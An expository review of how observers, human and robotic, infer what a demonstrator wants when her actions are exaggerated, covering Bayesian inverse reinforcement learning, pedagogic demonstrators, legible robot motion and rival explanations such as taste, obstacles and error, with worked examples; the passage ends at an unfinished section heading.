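# Teaching or a different goal? Explaining exaggerated behavior when inferring what someone wants

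## How an observer infers what someone wants from what she does

People often work out what someone wants by watching what she does, and computer scientists have spent more than two decades writing programs that do the same. People and these programs both rely on the assumption that people pursue their goals more or less efficiently. That assumption is hard to apply when someone plainly does more than the task requires.

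Suppose a cook who has just handled raw chicken washes her hands for a full minute, turning them over slowly under the tap. She may be teaching someone in the kitchen who has never prepared poultry that raw meat must not touch the other food. Or she may simply care about cleanliness more than most people do. The washing looks the same either way. The teaching half of the example comes from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), which contrasts the teaching cook with one who is only making dinner and would work as efficiently as she could while keeping the other food clean.

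Whether the woman was teaching or is unusually particular matters to an observer who will act on what he learns. Suppose a household robot watches her wash for a minute and will later cook for her. If she was teaching, the robot should keep raw chicken away from the salad, and an ordinary wash will do. If she is unusually particular, she will want the full minute every time.

The demonstrator is the person whose behavior someone observes, whether or not she means to teach. The observer is the person or machine that tries to infer what she wants. The learner is whoever she thinks she is teaching, which may be someone other than the observer. For example, the cook may be washing for her nephew's benefit while the robot watches.

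### The cheapest path as a baseline

Most of the formal work models the demonstrator's task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions she can take in each state, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or state and represents what she wants. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Unless stated otherwise, the reward function covers only the task, not what observers come to believe.

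One can use these parts to compute Q*(s, a), the total reward that follows if she takes action a in state s and then does the best she can from there on. She follows the efficient path if she takes the action with the highest Q* at every step. Exaggeration is a departure from the efficient path to the apparent goal.

Whether an action is exaggerated depends on its goal. A minute of hand-washing is wasteful if the cook only wants hands clean enough to chop lettuce, but it may be the efficient amount if her reward function puts a high value on spotless hands. An observer can therefore always try to explain away an apparent exaggeration by revising his guess about the goal, and people do tend to do this. *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that observers who see an apparently inefficient movement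 often still treat it as aimed at the physical world and add a further goal to account for it.

A smaller example, adapted from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), makes the arithmetic easy. A robot knows that pavement is fine to walk on and has to learn from a person's walk whether grass is fine too. In the original example, the two routes are equally good when the grass is fine. Here, the grass route is slightly longer and takes one extra unit of effort, so choosing it counts as an exaggeration. If the grass is off limits, stepping on it adds a penalty of two units. With the pavement route set at zero, the grass route has a value of −1 if the grass is fine and −3 if it is off limits.

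### From actions back to rewards

Nobody takes the best action every time, so the observer needs a rule that allows for lapses. The usual one makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a number called the temperature, written τ:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\{Q^*(s,a)/\tau\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q^*(s,a')/\tau\}}$$

At a temperature near zero, the demonstrator almost always does what is best for her, and at a very high temperature she picks at random. For a given temperature, the gap in value between two actions determines their relative probability. At a temperature of 1, an action one unit worse than the best is about 2.7 times less probable, and an action five units worse is about 150 times less probable. An observer can therefore explain a small detour as carelessness, but a large one is hard to explain as chance.

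Bayes' rule turns this around. The observer starts with a probability for each reward function he considers possible, multiplies it by the probability of the observed action under that function, and rescales so that the results add up to one:

$$P(R \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(a \mid s, R')\,P(R')}$$

The observer calculates the probability of a whole sequence of actions by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. The numbers below are for the grass case, with a temperature of 1 and an observer who starts undecided.

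| | Pavement | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the route if the grass is fine | 73% | 27% |
| Probability of the route if the grass is off limits | 95% | 5% |
| Observer's belief that the grass is fine, after seeing the route (50% before) | 43% | 85% |

An observer who sees someone walk over the grass once learns a lot about whether it is off limits for her, because she would hardly ever go there if it were. He learns only a little from seeing her walk on the pavement, since she would probably do that in either case.

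The choice rule and Bayes' rule together form the standard Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behavior instead of finding good behavior for given rewards. Ramachandran and Amir set out this version in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They wanted a probability for every candidate reward function because a typical problem provides too little information to identify a single one. Arora and Doshi make the same point in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with an extreme case. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behavior, since no action would then be a mistake.

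Ramachandran and Amir also explicitly assume that the person observed is trying to maximize her total reward from the task, and that her way of choosing actions stays the same over time, whatever happened at earlier steps. Both assumptions are reasonable for a commuter or a chess player, but a teacher can break them by giving up some reward to get a point across, and by acting differently at the same spot depending on what she thinks the learner has already understood.

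### Demonstrators who teach

Milli and Dragan call a person literal if she acts only to obtain reward from the task, as in the choice rule above. A pedagogic demonstrator also chooses her actions for what they will lead a learner to believe, so she needs a model of how he reasons. In the standard models, she assumes that he runs the inference just described and takes her to be literal. She then chooses actions that will lead him to the intended belief when he interprets them that way.

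There are two formulas for her in the literature, and they behave differently. The older one is in *Showing versus Doing*. There Ho and colleagues have her choose a whole trajectory j (a sequence of states and actions) in proportion to the belief in the true reward function R that it would leave in the learner's mind:

$$P_{\text{teach}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α sets how hard she tries. At zero she picks a trajectory at random, and as α grows she settles on whichever one leaves the learner surest of the truth. They illustrate this with a teacher who wants to convey the concept "even number" and could offer either 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. If she drew even numbers at random, with repeats allowed, the two sets would be equally probable. But a beginner who saw the first set would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2". A good example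 therefore has to fit the true concept and fit rival concepts badly.

With α at 1, the formula compares the learner's 85% after a grass walk with his 43% after a pavement walk, so the demonstrator takes the grass about 66% of the time. A literal walker with the same reward function would take it 27% of the time.

This formula accounts for the demonstrator's effort only through the learner's reasoning about it. If a ten-minute loop around the lawn were slightly more convincing than a straight crossing, she would favor the loop. The calculation also requires a finite list of trajectories, so Ho and colleagues had to limit the length of the trajectories and discard those that a literal demonstrator would almost never produce.

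Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced it with a formula that puts the cost back in. The demonstrator now follows the ordinary choice rule, but with a modified reward:

$$r' = r + \kappa \times (\text{belief gain})$$

Here r is the reward from the task, and the belief gain is how much the action raises the learner's probability for the truth, which is negative if the action misleads him. The number κ (kappa) is the weight she gives to teaching. When κ is zero she is a literal demonstrator, so the formula covers both kinds of person and every degree in between. Without discounting, the gains over a whole demonstration add up to the learner's final belief minus his first one, so she is rewarded for where he ends up and gets no extra reward for confusing him and then correcting him. Milli and Dragan use the same formula in their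 experiments.

Crossing the grass raises the learner's belief from 50% to 85%, a gain of 0.35, while taking the pavement lowers it by about 0.07. The difference is 0.42, and crossing takes one unit of effort, so crossing is the better choice for her once κ exceeds about 2.4. If κ is 5, meaning that moving the learner from complete disbelief to certainty is worth five units of effort to her, she crosses 75% of the time.

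κ reflects how useful teaching is to her, not a liking for teaching itself. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues study a game in which a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows it. She benefits from informing the robot only because that helps it do the job well. Teaching still emerges, and they conclude that designers should expect users to depart from expert performance in order to communicate the objective. Experiments in which people show a task to somebody else support this conclusion.

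### Two causes of one deviation

The walker with κ at 5 crosses the grass 75% of the time because she wants the learner to know that the grass is fine. A second woman has no one to teach but likes the feel of grass underfoot, which is worth 2.08 units to her. For her the longer route is worth 1.08 in all, and the choice rule again gives 75%. The two explanations are confounded on this choice because they predict the same observations, so an observer cannot use those observations to tell which explanation is right.

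An observer who never considers teaching will not notice when he mistakes it for something else. Ho and colleagues mention a parent who folds shoelaces into clear "bunny ears" for a child. A naive observer considers only task goals, so he has to conclude that the ears help with the tying. The observer of the lawn can make the same mistake if he adds "she likes grass" to his list, gives the three reward functions equal starting probabilities, and assumes that she is literal. After one crossing, he puts 70% on her liking grass and only 25% on the grass being merely fine. If she was teaching, he has mistaken her lesson for a preference she does not have.

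Once the observer does consider teaching as a possible cause, his reasoning follows a familiar pattern, which Wellman and Henrion (1993) describe in *Explaining 'explaining away'*. Confirming one cause of an event reduces the need to invoke the others. In the kitchen example, suppose that one cook in five is teaching and that, independently, one in five is unusually particular about cleanliness. Either cause alone leads a cook to wash for a minute about 80% of the time, and cooks with neither do so 5% of the time. Seeing the long wash raises the probability that this cook is particular from 20% to 51%. If the observer then learns that she is teaching, the probability falls to 23%. If he learns that she is not, it rises to 80%. Before he saw the washing, learning whether she was teaching would not have changed his estimate of how particular she is. It does afterward because either cause could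 explain the washing.

Explaining away depends on the causes being independent, and in a real kitchen they may not be. Someone who cares a lot about germs is probably also more eager than most to teach others about them. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, point out that a positive correlation between causes weakens explaining away and, if strong enough, reverses it, so that learning one cause is present makes the other more probable. They also note that people usually explain away less than the probabilities warrant. A human observer who learns that the cook was teaching may therefore still overestimate how fussy she is.

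Nothing stops both causes from being present at once, either. Royka and colleagues concede that their own studies treated acting on the world and communicating as alternatives, when a single action is often both. So the observer's question has two unknowns, the reward function R and the weight on teaching κ, and one deviation D from the cheapest path to inform him about the pair:

$$P(R, \kappa \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R, \kappa)\,P(R, \kappa)$$

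*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes an observer who reasons jointly about what a demonstrator knows and whether she is trying to show it, though it concentrates on simpler cases. The most important comparison here is between teaching, which is an ordinary reward function with κ above zero, and taste, which is an unusual reward function with κ at zero. The observer multiplies his prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the deviation is under one explanation than under the other. Crossing the grass is about 2.8 times as probable under either explanation as it is for a literal walker with no special liking for grass, so he has some reason to think that one of them is true. The likelihood ratio of teaching to taste is 1, so his odds between those two don't change.

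## How teaching changes the way people act

The teaching explanation is useful to an observer only if people who are teaching act predictably differently from people who are not. The formulas for a pedagogic demonstrator predict that when several routes are equally short, she will take the one that best rules out the learner's other guesses. They also predict that she will detour through places the learner is unsure about, and repeat an informative step if doing so barely lowers her reward. A literal demonstrator with the same reward function has no reason to do any of this.

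### Choosing between equally short paths

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online and excluded one because of missing data. Each participant moved around a small grid with three possible goals, knowing which one held the reward. The researchers paid the "Do" group for reaching that goal, and the "Show" group according to the performance of a partner who saw their moves but didn't know where the reward was.

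To reach one of the goals, a person could go right and then up, or up and then right. Both routes were the same length, but going up first made the person's goal clearer, because someone heading for a different goal would also start by going right. Another goal offered a similar choice. Across these two goals, the Show group took the clearer path an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the Do group.

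In the model, a clearer path helps the observer even when he sees which goal it ends at, because demonstrators sometimes end up at the wrong goal. Suppose that someone heading for goal X takes each of two short paths half the time. Someone heading for goal Y ends up at X by mistake 4% of the time along the path that starts out toward Y, and 1% of the time along the other. An observer who starts undecided is then 93% sure that the goal is X after seeing the path that starts toward Y, and 98% sure after seeing the other. The gain is small, but it would be larger if the observer had to guess before the demonstrator arrived.

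For the third goal, the model predicted no difference between the groups, but the Show group more often took a path with several changes of direction (0.83 trials per person against 0.26). Ho and colleagues suggest that these people zigzagged to look as if they were heading straight for a goal that lay diagonally across the grid. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the data. People who teach may have ideas about what looks clear that the model leaves out.

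### Detours and loops

The second experiment gave people something harder to convey. Players crossed a grid to a yellow tile, which earned them points and ended the round. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan were each either safe or dangerous, so there were eight possible reward functions. Players lost two points for each step on a dangerous color and none for a safe one. After everyone practiced with all eight reward functions, the experimenters told both groups which colors were safe. They also told players in the Show group that another person would watch their moves and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would count toward their own bonus.

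The different grid matters because, if the partner had to cross the same one, the best lesson would be an ordinary crossing for him to copy. Ho and colleagues make this point in *Communication in Action*, their longer account of this experiment.

The Do group took efficient routes. People in the Show group detoured through several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colors met. On average, they returned 1.38 times to a tile they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times in the Do group.

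A seemingly pointless loop can help teach an observer which colors are safe, because every extra step on a colored tile adds evidence. Suppose a person can continue equally well over a white tile or an orange one. At a temperature of 1, she picks the orange tile half the time if it is safe, and about 12% of the time if she loses two points by stepping on it. An undecided observer who sees her step on it becomes 81% sure that orange is safe. A second such step makes him 95% sure, and a third 99%. Since the first few steps add most of the certainty, a teacher who lost points for each step would soon stop.

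In this experiment, though, extra steps took time but lost no points, so the Show group won as many points as the Do group despite their wandering. The result shows that people will take trouble to teach, but not whether they will give up any of the reward to do so.

Randomness alone also does not explain the Show group's detours and loops. Ho and colleagues fitted two models to each person's moves: a literal planner, whose moves become more random as its temperature rises, and a pedagogic planner, which has three more adjustable numbers and includes the literal planner as a special case. The pedagogic planner can therefore always fit at least as well, so they tested whether it fit better than the added flexibility would explain. The usual test statistic averages about 3 per person when the three extra numbers capture only noise. It averaged 3.47 in the Do group, so they could not reject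 the literal planner (p = 0.15). In the Show group it averaged 13.50, and they decisively rejected the literal planner.

Ho and colleagues also simulated an observer that did not know which instructions a person had received and had to infer both which colors were safe and whether the person meant to inform anyone. The observer rated people in the Show group as more likely to be trying to inform than people in the Do group. The regression coefficient was 0.09 (standard error 0.03), on a probability scale from zero to one.

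The behavior carries some evidence of teaching, but not much. A rise of 0.09 would take an undecided observer from 50% to 59%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. The simulated observer also had an easier task than the observer of the lawn. All eight of its reward functions made a colored tile either neutral or bad. None described a person who likes walking on orange, and such a person would also linger on orange tiles and circle back to them. The coefficient therefore measures how well the observer could tell teaching from ordinary play when liking colored tiles was not a possible explanation.

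The demonstrations worked as lessons. When Ho and colleagues showed the recorded crossings to new participants, the odds of judging a color correctly were about 1.5 times as high for crossings by the Show group. Telling viewers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by about another 14%. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which had no concept of teaching, also recovered the true rewards better from the Show group's paths. A learner can therefore benefit from teaching without recognizing it as teaching, at least when the learner's list of possible reward functions includes the right one and no plausible wrong ones.

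### Giving up reward to inform

The Show group had a reason to teach because they earned their partner's points. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the robot's success also counts as the person's own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate, for one example, how much reward the person should give up on her own turn so that the robot does better on its turn.

A person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between zero and one that only she knows.

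Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thought only about her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot takes her for a literal demonstrator. If she made two staples, it would conclude that she prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and make 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she made one of each, it would conclude that she values the two equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

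Making one of each is the better choice for her whenever

$$1 + 50 \ge (2 + 90)\,\max(\theta,\, 1-\theta)$$

The pedagogic demonstrator makes one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), while a literal demonstrator would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. At the edges of this range, the pedagogic demonstrator gives up about a tenth of what she could have earned on her turn.

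The sacrifice is worthwhile because the robot makes many more items than she does, so even a slightly better guess about her preferences matters a lot. If the robot were to make only a few items, she would have much less reason to give anything up. The example also shows that a good lesson doesn't have to be strictly accurate. At 0.49 she does not value paperclips and staples equally, but a robot that believes she values them equally will make what she wants. An observer who assumed her choice exactly reflected her preferences would be slightly wrong about them.

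Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated demonstrators on a navigation task, with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. In their illustrated example, the literal demonstrator goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that spot is. The teaching demonstrator also visits another good area. Across the simulations, robots that learned from teaching demonstrators later made better choices on their own than robots that learned from literal ones.

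The robot learned the most from teaching when it assumed people were somewhere between random and perfectly efficient. A robot that expects people to move at random learns nothing from any path. If it expects perfection, the teacher has no way to show it which reward function is right, because many different ones lead to the same perfect path.

These results show what a rational teacher would do. Another experiment in *Communication in Action* tested whether real people will give up points to teach. Players lost one point for each step and ten for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles carried the player over the next tile 75% of the time if they were strong and 25% of the time if they were weak. The experimenters told all 80 players which kind they had. The 39 people in the Do group just played the game. The 41 in the Show group also won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner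 who watched them could tell if the jumpers were strong or weak.

A player who tries to jump over a red tile loses 2.5 points on average if the jumpers are strong and 7.5 if they are weak, so trying suggests that she knows they are strong, even if the jump fails. A right answer from her partner is worth 100 points more to a teacher than a wrong one, so she recovers the 2.5 points if the jump makes him just 2.5 percentage points more likely to be right.

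Ho and colleagues found that the Show group jumped more often than the Do group, and that a larger share of their jumps were risky. If these players had expected the partner only to count how often jumps succeeded, they would have had no reason to add risk, because safe jumps would have given him the same statistics. The risky jumps make sense if they expected him to ask why anyone would take such a chance. So people take extra risks to teach, at least when they benefit from a partner's success.

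When Ho and colleagues repeated their model comparison on this experiment's data, the pedagogic planner fit significantly better in both groups. The statistic that should average 3 by chance averaged about 32 per person in the Show group and about 4.5 in the Do group, even though nobody had asked the Do group to teach. So if a teaching model fits someone's behavior a little better than a literal one, that alone doesn't show that she is teaching.

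### How far a movement can be exaggerated

Roboticists have studied exaggeration by designing robots whose movements show people what the robot is about to do. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two properties that are easy to confuse. A movement is predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer work out the goal quickly and confidently. Their experiments supported their prediction that the two properties can conflict.

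When a robot arm reaches for the right-hand cup of two, the direct path is the predictable one, but for much of the way it could lead to either cup. If the arm swings out to the right, away from the other cup, the path is longer but an observer can tell sooner which cup the arm is reaching for.

The observer in their model looks at the path so far and asks how much longer or costlier it would make the trip to each goal G:

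$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto \exp\{-\text{extra cost}(G)\}\,P(G)$$

The extra cost for each cup is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of finishing from there, minus the lowest cost of the whole trip. Suppose that partway along the direct path the extra cost is zero for the right-hand cup and 0.5 for the left-hand one. An observer who started out undecided is then 62% sure that the robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. If the arm swings outward instead, the extra cost might rise to 0.5 for the right-hand cup and 2 for the left-hand one. The observer is then 82% sure, because the swing is wasteful for either cup but much more wasteful for the left-hand one.

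A path's legibility score is the average probability that an observer assigns to the true goal over the path, with more weight on the early part. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa wrote a program that searches for the path with the highest score. They found that in a scene with two goals, the score can keep rising as the path bends further from the rival goal. The formula doesn't identify when a bend becomes absurd, because its model of the observer assigns no probability to the robot wanting anything other than those two goals.

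Dragan and Srinivasa made seven videos of a dot moving toward one of two goals, with ceilings on the path's cost ranging from the lowest possible value to 320. Viewers stopped the video as soon as they felt sure which goal the dot was heading for, and scored more points the earlier they were right. Data from 297 people showed that moderate exaggeration helped. Every path with a ceiling of 20 or more scored higher than the direct one, and the score peaked at a ceiling of 40.

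They had expected the score to fall beyond 40, but it did not fall significantly. Individual answers showed that viewers of the most exaggerated path either guessed at the very start or waited until the end, so the score gave little information about the middle of the movement. They therefore ran a second study with 90 people, who saw only the first half of a path, then named a goal and rated both their confidence and how strongly they believed the dot was heading for neither goal.

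This time, people were less often right and less confident at a ceiling of 320 than at 40, and they believed much more strongly that the dot was going to neither goal. The evidence is strongest for this last difference (p < 0.001). Dragan and Srinivasa print a p-value of 0.45 for the difference in confidence, but this is probably a misprint, since their test statistic (2.43, with 57 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.02.

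The number 40 is specific to that scene, and the viewers were judging a dot and were asked about "neither goal". Still, the finding limits what teaching can explain. Exaggeration helps a learner only while he believes that the demonstrator is pursuing one of the goals on his list, so a sensible teacher who knows this will stop before the learner starts looking for other goals. If a woman crosses the lawn once and carries on, she may be showing that the grass is fine. If she walks around it for ten minutes, a learner will probably start to think that she has lost something or is exercising, and an observer has reason to doubt that the whole walk was a lesson about grass.

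The right amount of exaggeration also depends on the scene. Dragan and Srinivasa show that the closer together two goals are, the more the path has to bend to show which one is meant. When the true goal is the middle one of three, the most legible path is the direct one, since a bend to either side would suggest one of the other goals. A teacher moving toward the middle goal therefore has no useful way to exaggerate, and someone watching her efficient movement will see no sign that she is teaching.

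### Teaching without exaggeration

A teacher may not need to exaggerate, even where exaggeration would work. In the first grid experiment by Ho and colleagues, the clearer paths to the goals were no longer than the others. Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger (2023) tested this kind of efficient signaling more directly in *Guiding Inference*. They define signaling as shaping one's behavior to help an observer learn something, whether or not the observer notices that the help was intended.

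In one example, an employee can reach the copy room by either of two corridors, one of which also leads to the break room. If her boss is watching, she may take the corridor that leads only to the copy room. She walks no farther than necessary, but her choice makes it clear that she is going to the copy room and not the break room.

In the experiment, 80 people each played eight rounds on grids that contained rocks and three pieces of fruit. Every player had to reach one particular fruit, the target. The "alone" group had no other task, while the "signaling" group knew that other people would later watch their moves one at a time and try to guess the target as quickly as possible. One well-chosen move was enough to set the target apart from the other fruit on easy grids, but it took several moves on difficult ones.

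The signaling group kept their paths short, though nobody told them to. Of the 640 paths in both groups, 604 were as short as possible, and the signaling group took no more extra steps than the alone group. The few longer paths in the signaling group looked like mistakes, such as going too far and turning back, rather than attempts to make the target clearer.

The two groups chose different efficient paths. Royka and colleagues used a simulated observer to infer the target fruit from these paths, assuming that players move efficiently toward a fruit. The correct fruit received a higher probability when the path came from the signaling group. The difference was greatest early on and shrank with each step, since every path eventually reveals its target. All the signaling participants said afterward that they had tried to help the observer.

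People looped and detoured across the colored tiles because they could not teach a partner about all three colors by crossing efficiently. With the fruit, an efficient path could convey everything the observer needed. Royka and colleagues conclude that people add inefficiency when efficient action is not enough to make their point. On this account, exaggeration depends partly on what there is to teach and partly on which free choices the setting offers, so a person who does not exaggerate may still want to teach.

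People can partly recognize efficient signals. Royka and colleagues showed 41 new participants 24 of the paths, all of minimal length, and asked them to rate whether each came from someone playing alone or someone signaling. The average ratings correlated at 0.65 with how often the path had in fact come from the signaling group. But the participants knew in advance that some players were signaling, and Royka and colleagues say it is an open question whether people would suspect this without being told.

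Sometimes the person signaling would prefer that nobody notice the signal. Royka and colleagues describe a woman walking late at night behind a slower stranger. She has to cross the road anyway, so she crosses early to avoid worrying him. He only has to see that she is going another way, and the signal works just as well if he never learns it was meant for him.

The lawn example gives a rough idea of how much an efficient action can reveal about whether someone is teaching. Suppose, as in the original version, that the grass route is no longer than the pavement when the grass is fine. A literal walker who knows the grass is fine then takes each route half the time. A teacher with κ at 5 crosses the grass about 90% of the time, because crossing it leaves an undecided learner 81% sure that the grass is fine, while taking the pavement leaves him only 36% sure. Seeing her on the grass is therefore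 1.8 times as probable if she is teaching as if she is a literal walker with no special liking for grass, even though she has taken no extra steps. When the grass route was longer, the ratio was 2.8.

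## What else can explain an inefficient action

The ratio of 2.8 compares the teacher with only one other kind of walker, but many others would also take the longer route. Some want something the observer has not thought of. Others want nothing unusual, but their usual path is blocked, they lack a piece of information, they make a mistake, or they walk that way everywhere. These explanations have different implications for the grass, so an observer who groups them all as "not teaching" will sometimes draw the wrong conclusion.

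### Other things she might want

The simplest explanation is a second goal. Suppose there is a postbox on the far side of the lawn and the woman has a letter to post. The grass route is the most efficient way to do both errands, and the observer called it an exaggeration only because he didn't know about the letter. If posting it is worth 2.08 units to her, she crosses 75% of the time, as often as the woman who likes the feel of grass.

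That woman wants to reach the same place as everyone else, but she likes one means of getting there for its own sake. The same is true of a carpenter who prefers a hand plane to a faster power tool, or a driver who takes the coast road. Her liking for grass differs from a second goal because it gives her a reason to cross on every trip, while a second goal would be over once she reached it.

Caring more than most people about reaching the other side would not explain why the walker takes the harder route, because both routes get her there. People do infer desire from effort from an early age. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed infants an agent that reached two goals equally often but worked harder for one of them. The infants expected it to prefer that goal. This inference makes sense when the agent has no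 easier way to reach the goal, but the walker does have one. Extra effort is a sign of a stronger desire only if it brings more of what the person wants, as it does for the cook, whose hands get cleaner the longer she washes.

A person may also want to perform the movement itself. Someone who dances across the lawn may not care where she ends up. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, tested when adults arrive at this explanation. They showed 128 people an animated character, Tim, who jumped, slid left and back, jumped, slid right and back, then started again. For 26 viewers, the scene contained colored balls and boxes, so Tim seemed to be sorting the balls by color, and all 26 said this was his intention. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Of these, 50 said he intended the movements themselves, and 33 said he had an unseen external goal,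 such as reaching for something overhead.

Viewers who gave different answers also made different predictions. Schachner and Carey showed them Tim's next move and asked whether they had expected it. Of the 43 viewers who thought movement was the goal, 36 gave answers that fit a continuing left-right pattern. Of the 26 who had named an outside goal, 15 did so, about as many as would be expected from guessing.

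The movements also had to look deliberate. In a second experiment, a machine pushed Tim along the same path while he slept, and none of 30 viewers named the movements as his goal, compared with 14 of 30 who saw him move by himself. In a third, Tim held a star and hopped toward a box with a star on it. Nobody thought hopping was his goal when he hopped straight toward the box, but 10 of 30 viewers did when he hopped toward it and back. Adding more hops back and forth made little difference (12, 13 and 10 of 30). The box no longer explained Tim's path once he had turned back, and further repetition did not make it a worse explanation.

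Schachner and Carey give a Bayesian reason why people turn last to the explanation that someone is moving for the sake of the movement itself. Any movement could be the goal, so the observer must divide the probability of this explanation among a huge number of movements. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that a person wants to make some movement for its own sake, and divides this evenly among 1,000 movements. Each one gets 0.02%. A physical goal with a starting probability of only 1%, which would produce the observed path half the time, gets 0.5%, or 25 times as much. Movement for its own sake becomes the more probable explanation only when physical goals explain the path very poorly. If they have a combined starting probability of 80% but would produce the path only once in 100,000 tries, the movement explanation is 25 times as probable as all of them together.

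By the same arithmetic, an observer should be wary of inventing tastes to explain what he sees. Many people like grass, but a liking for crossing this lawn at this angle is one of countless preferences he could make up to fit a single walk, and he should give each of them a very low starting probability.

The remaining case concerns what other people think of her. If two people take the shortest path to a door, an observer learns nothing about their relationship, since each would have taken it anyway. But if both take the same pointless loop, probably one copied the other or they learned it in the same place. *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* (Bas and Mascaro, 2023) tested whether 15-month-olds make this distinction.

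The infants watched two characters follow equally long and complicated paths to a target. Walls made one character's path the shortest available, while the other character ignored a much shorter route. For half of the infants, a third character copied both paths, and for the other half it only watched. The third character then approached one of the first two. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. When the third character had only watched, they looked for an average of 17.5 seconds if it approached the inefficient character and 10.1 seconds if it approached the efficient one. When it had copied both paths, the averages were 14.0 seconds for the inefficient character and 21.4 for the efficient one. The infants apparently expected the third character to approach the inefficient one after copying its detour.

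Only 32 infants took part, and Bas and Mascaro acknowledge that the infants may have reacted to the detour because it was unpredictable rather than because it was wasteful. The study also concerns how viewers interpret a shared detour, not why people take one. But if viewers treat a shared detour as a sign of a bond, a person who wants to show that she belongs has a reason to copy someone else's detour.

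Suppose the members of a walking club always cross the lawn at the same corner, and a newcomer starts crossing there too, to tell people something about herself. To explain this, the observer has to add a term to the newcomer's reward function for what others believe about her. Like a teacher, she acts to change someone's beliefs. But a learner who took her crossing as a lesson about the grass would be mistaken, since she would cross with the club even if she rather disliked the grass.

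People may also exaggerate an action to communicate something other than what a task is worth. Sacheli and colleagues (2026) describe two friends lifting a heavy box, one of whom might exaggerate slowing down to help them coordinate. She is showing her friend how she will move next, and he may already know exactly what she wants.

### Causes besides teaching and reward

Suppose the woman wants nothing unusual, but ice covers part of the pavement where the observer can't see it. If the ice makes the pavement 2.08 units worse, she again crosses the grass 75% of the time, because the choice rule depends only on the difference between the two routes. She isn't exaggerating, because the grass is now the better route. Her crossing is weaker evidence that the grass is fine, because she would sometimes step on forbidden grass to avoid the ice. An undecided observer who knew about the ice would end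 up 72% sure that the grass is fine, compared with 85% if the pavement were clear.

She may also be wrong about the situation. If she believes dry pavement is icy, she acts as if it were, so the observer has to calculate Q* with the costs she expects, not the real ones. If she hasn't seen a "keep off the grass" sign, her crossing isn't evidence that the rules allow it. She may also cross to find out whether the ground is wet, in which case she makes an effort to improve her own beliefs, much as a teacher does to improve someone else's.

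An error differs from ignorance because the walker knows which route is better and still fails to take it. The choice rule represents carelessness as a higher temperature. At a temperature of 1, a literal walker takes the longer route 27% of the time, and at 3 she takes it about 42% of the time. She never takes it more than half the time, however careless she is, because carelessness alone cannot make her favor the worse route. One crossing is therefore at least 1.5 times as probable from the teacher with κ at 5 as from a careless walker. Carelessness also makes actions less informative about rewards. At a temperature of 3, an undecided observer who saw her on the grass would be only 61% sure that it is fine.

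Finally, people differ in how they move. Some take wide turns or wander along every street, and an observer who compares them with a perfectly efficient walker will keep inferring goals they don't have. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger, in *Beyond rationality* (2020), propose that people judge efficiency against a baseline for each individual. In their first experiment, people quickly learned someone's habitual movements and discounted them when inferring that person's goal. In their second, whether people explained an unnecessary movement by a goal depended on how inefficient it was for that person, not on how inefficient the path was in itself. They published the work as an abstract without figures, so it is unclear how fully people correct for individual habits.

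An inefficient action can be much weaker evidence of teaching if the person often acts that way anyway. Suppose the woman takes the longer of two routes 60% of the time wherever she goes, for no particular reason. She is then only 1.25 times as likely to be on the grass when she is teaching as when she is walking as usual, compared with 2.8 times without this habit.

| Explanation | Why she crosses the grass | What follows about the grass |
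|---|---|---|
| Second goal | The postbox is on the far side | She doesn't mind it enough to leave the letter unposted |
| Liking for the means | She enjoys walking on it | It is better than merely fine for her |
| Movement as the goal | She wants to make this particular walk | It may matter only as a place to walk |
| Group membership | The rest of her club crosses here | Very little, since she would put up with some dislike of it |
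| Hidden obstacle | Ice covers the pavement | It is probably fine, but the evidence is weaker |
| Ignorance | She hasn't seen the sign | Nothing about whether the rules allow it |
| Error | She wasn't paying attention | Less, the more careless she is |
| Personal style | She wanders wherever she goes | She has no special reason to prefer it |

### When an action looks like a message

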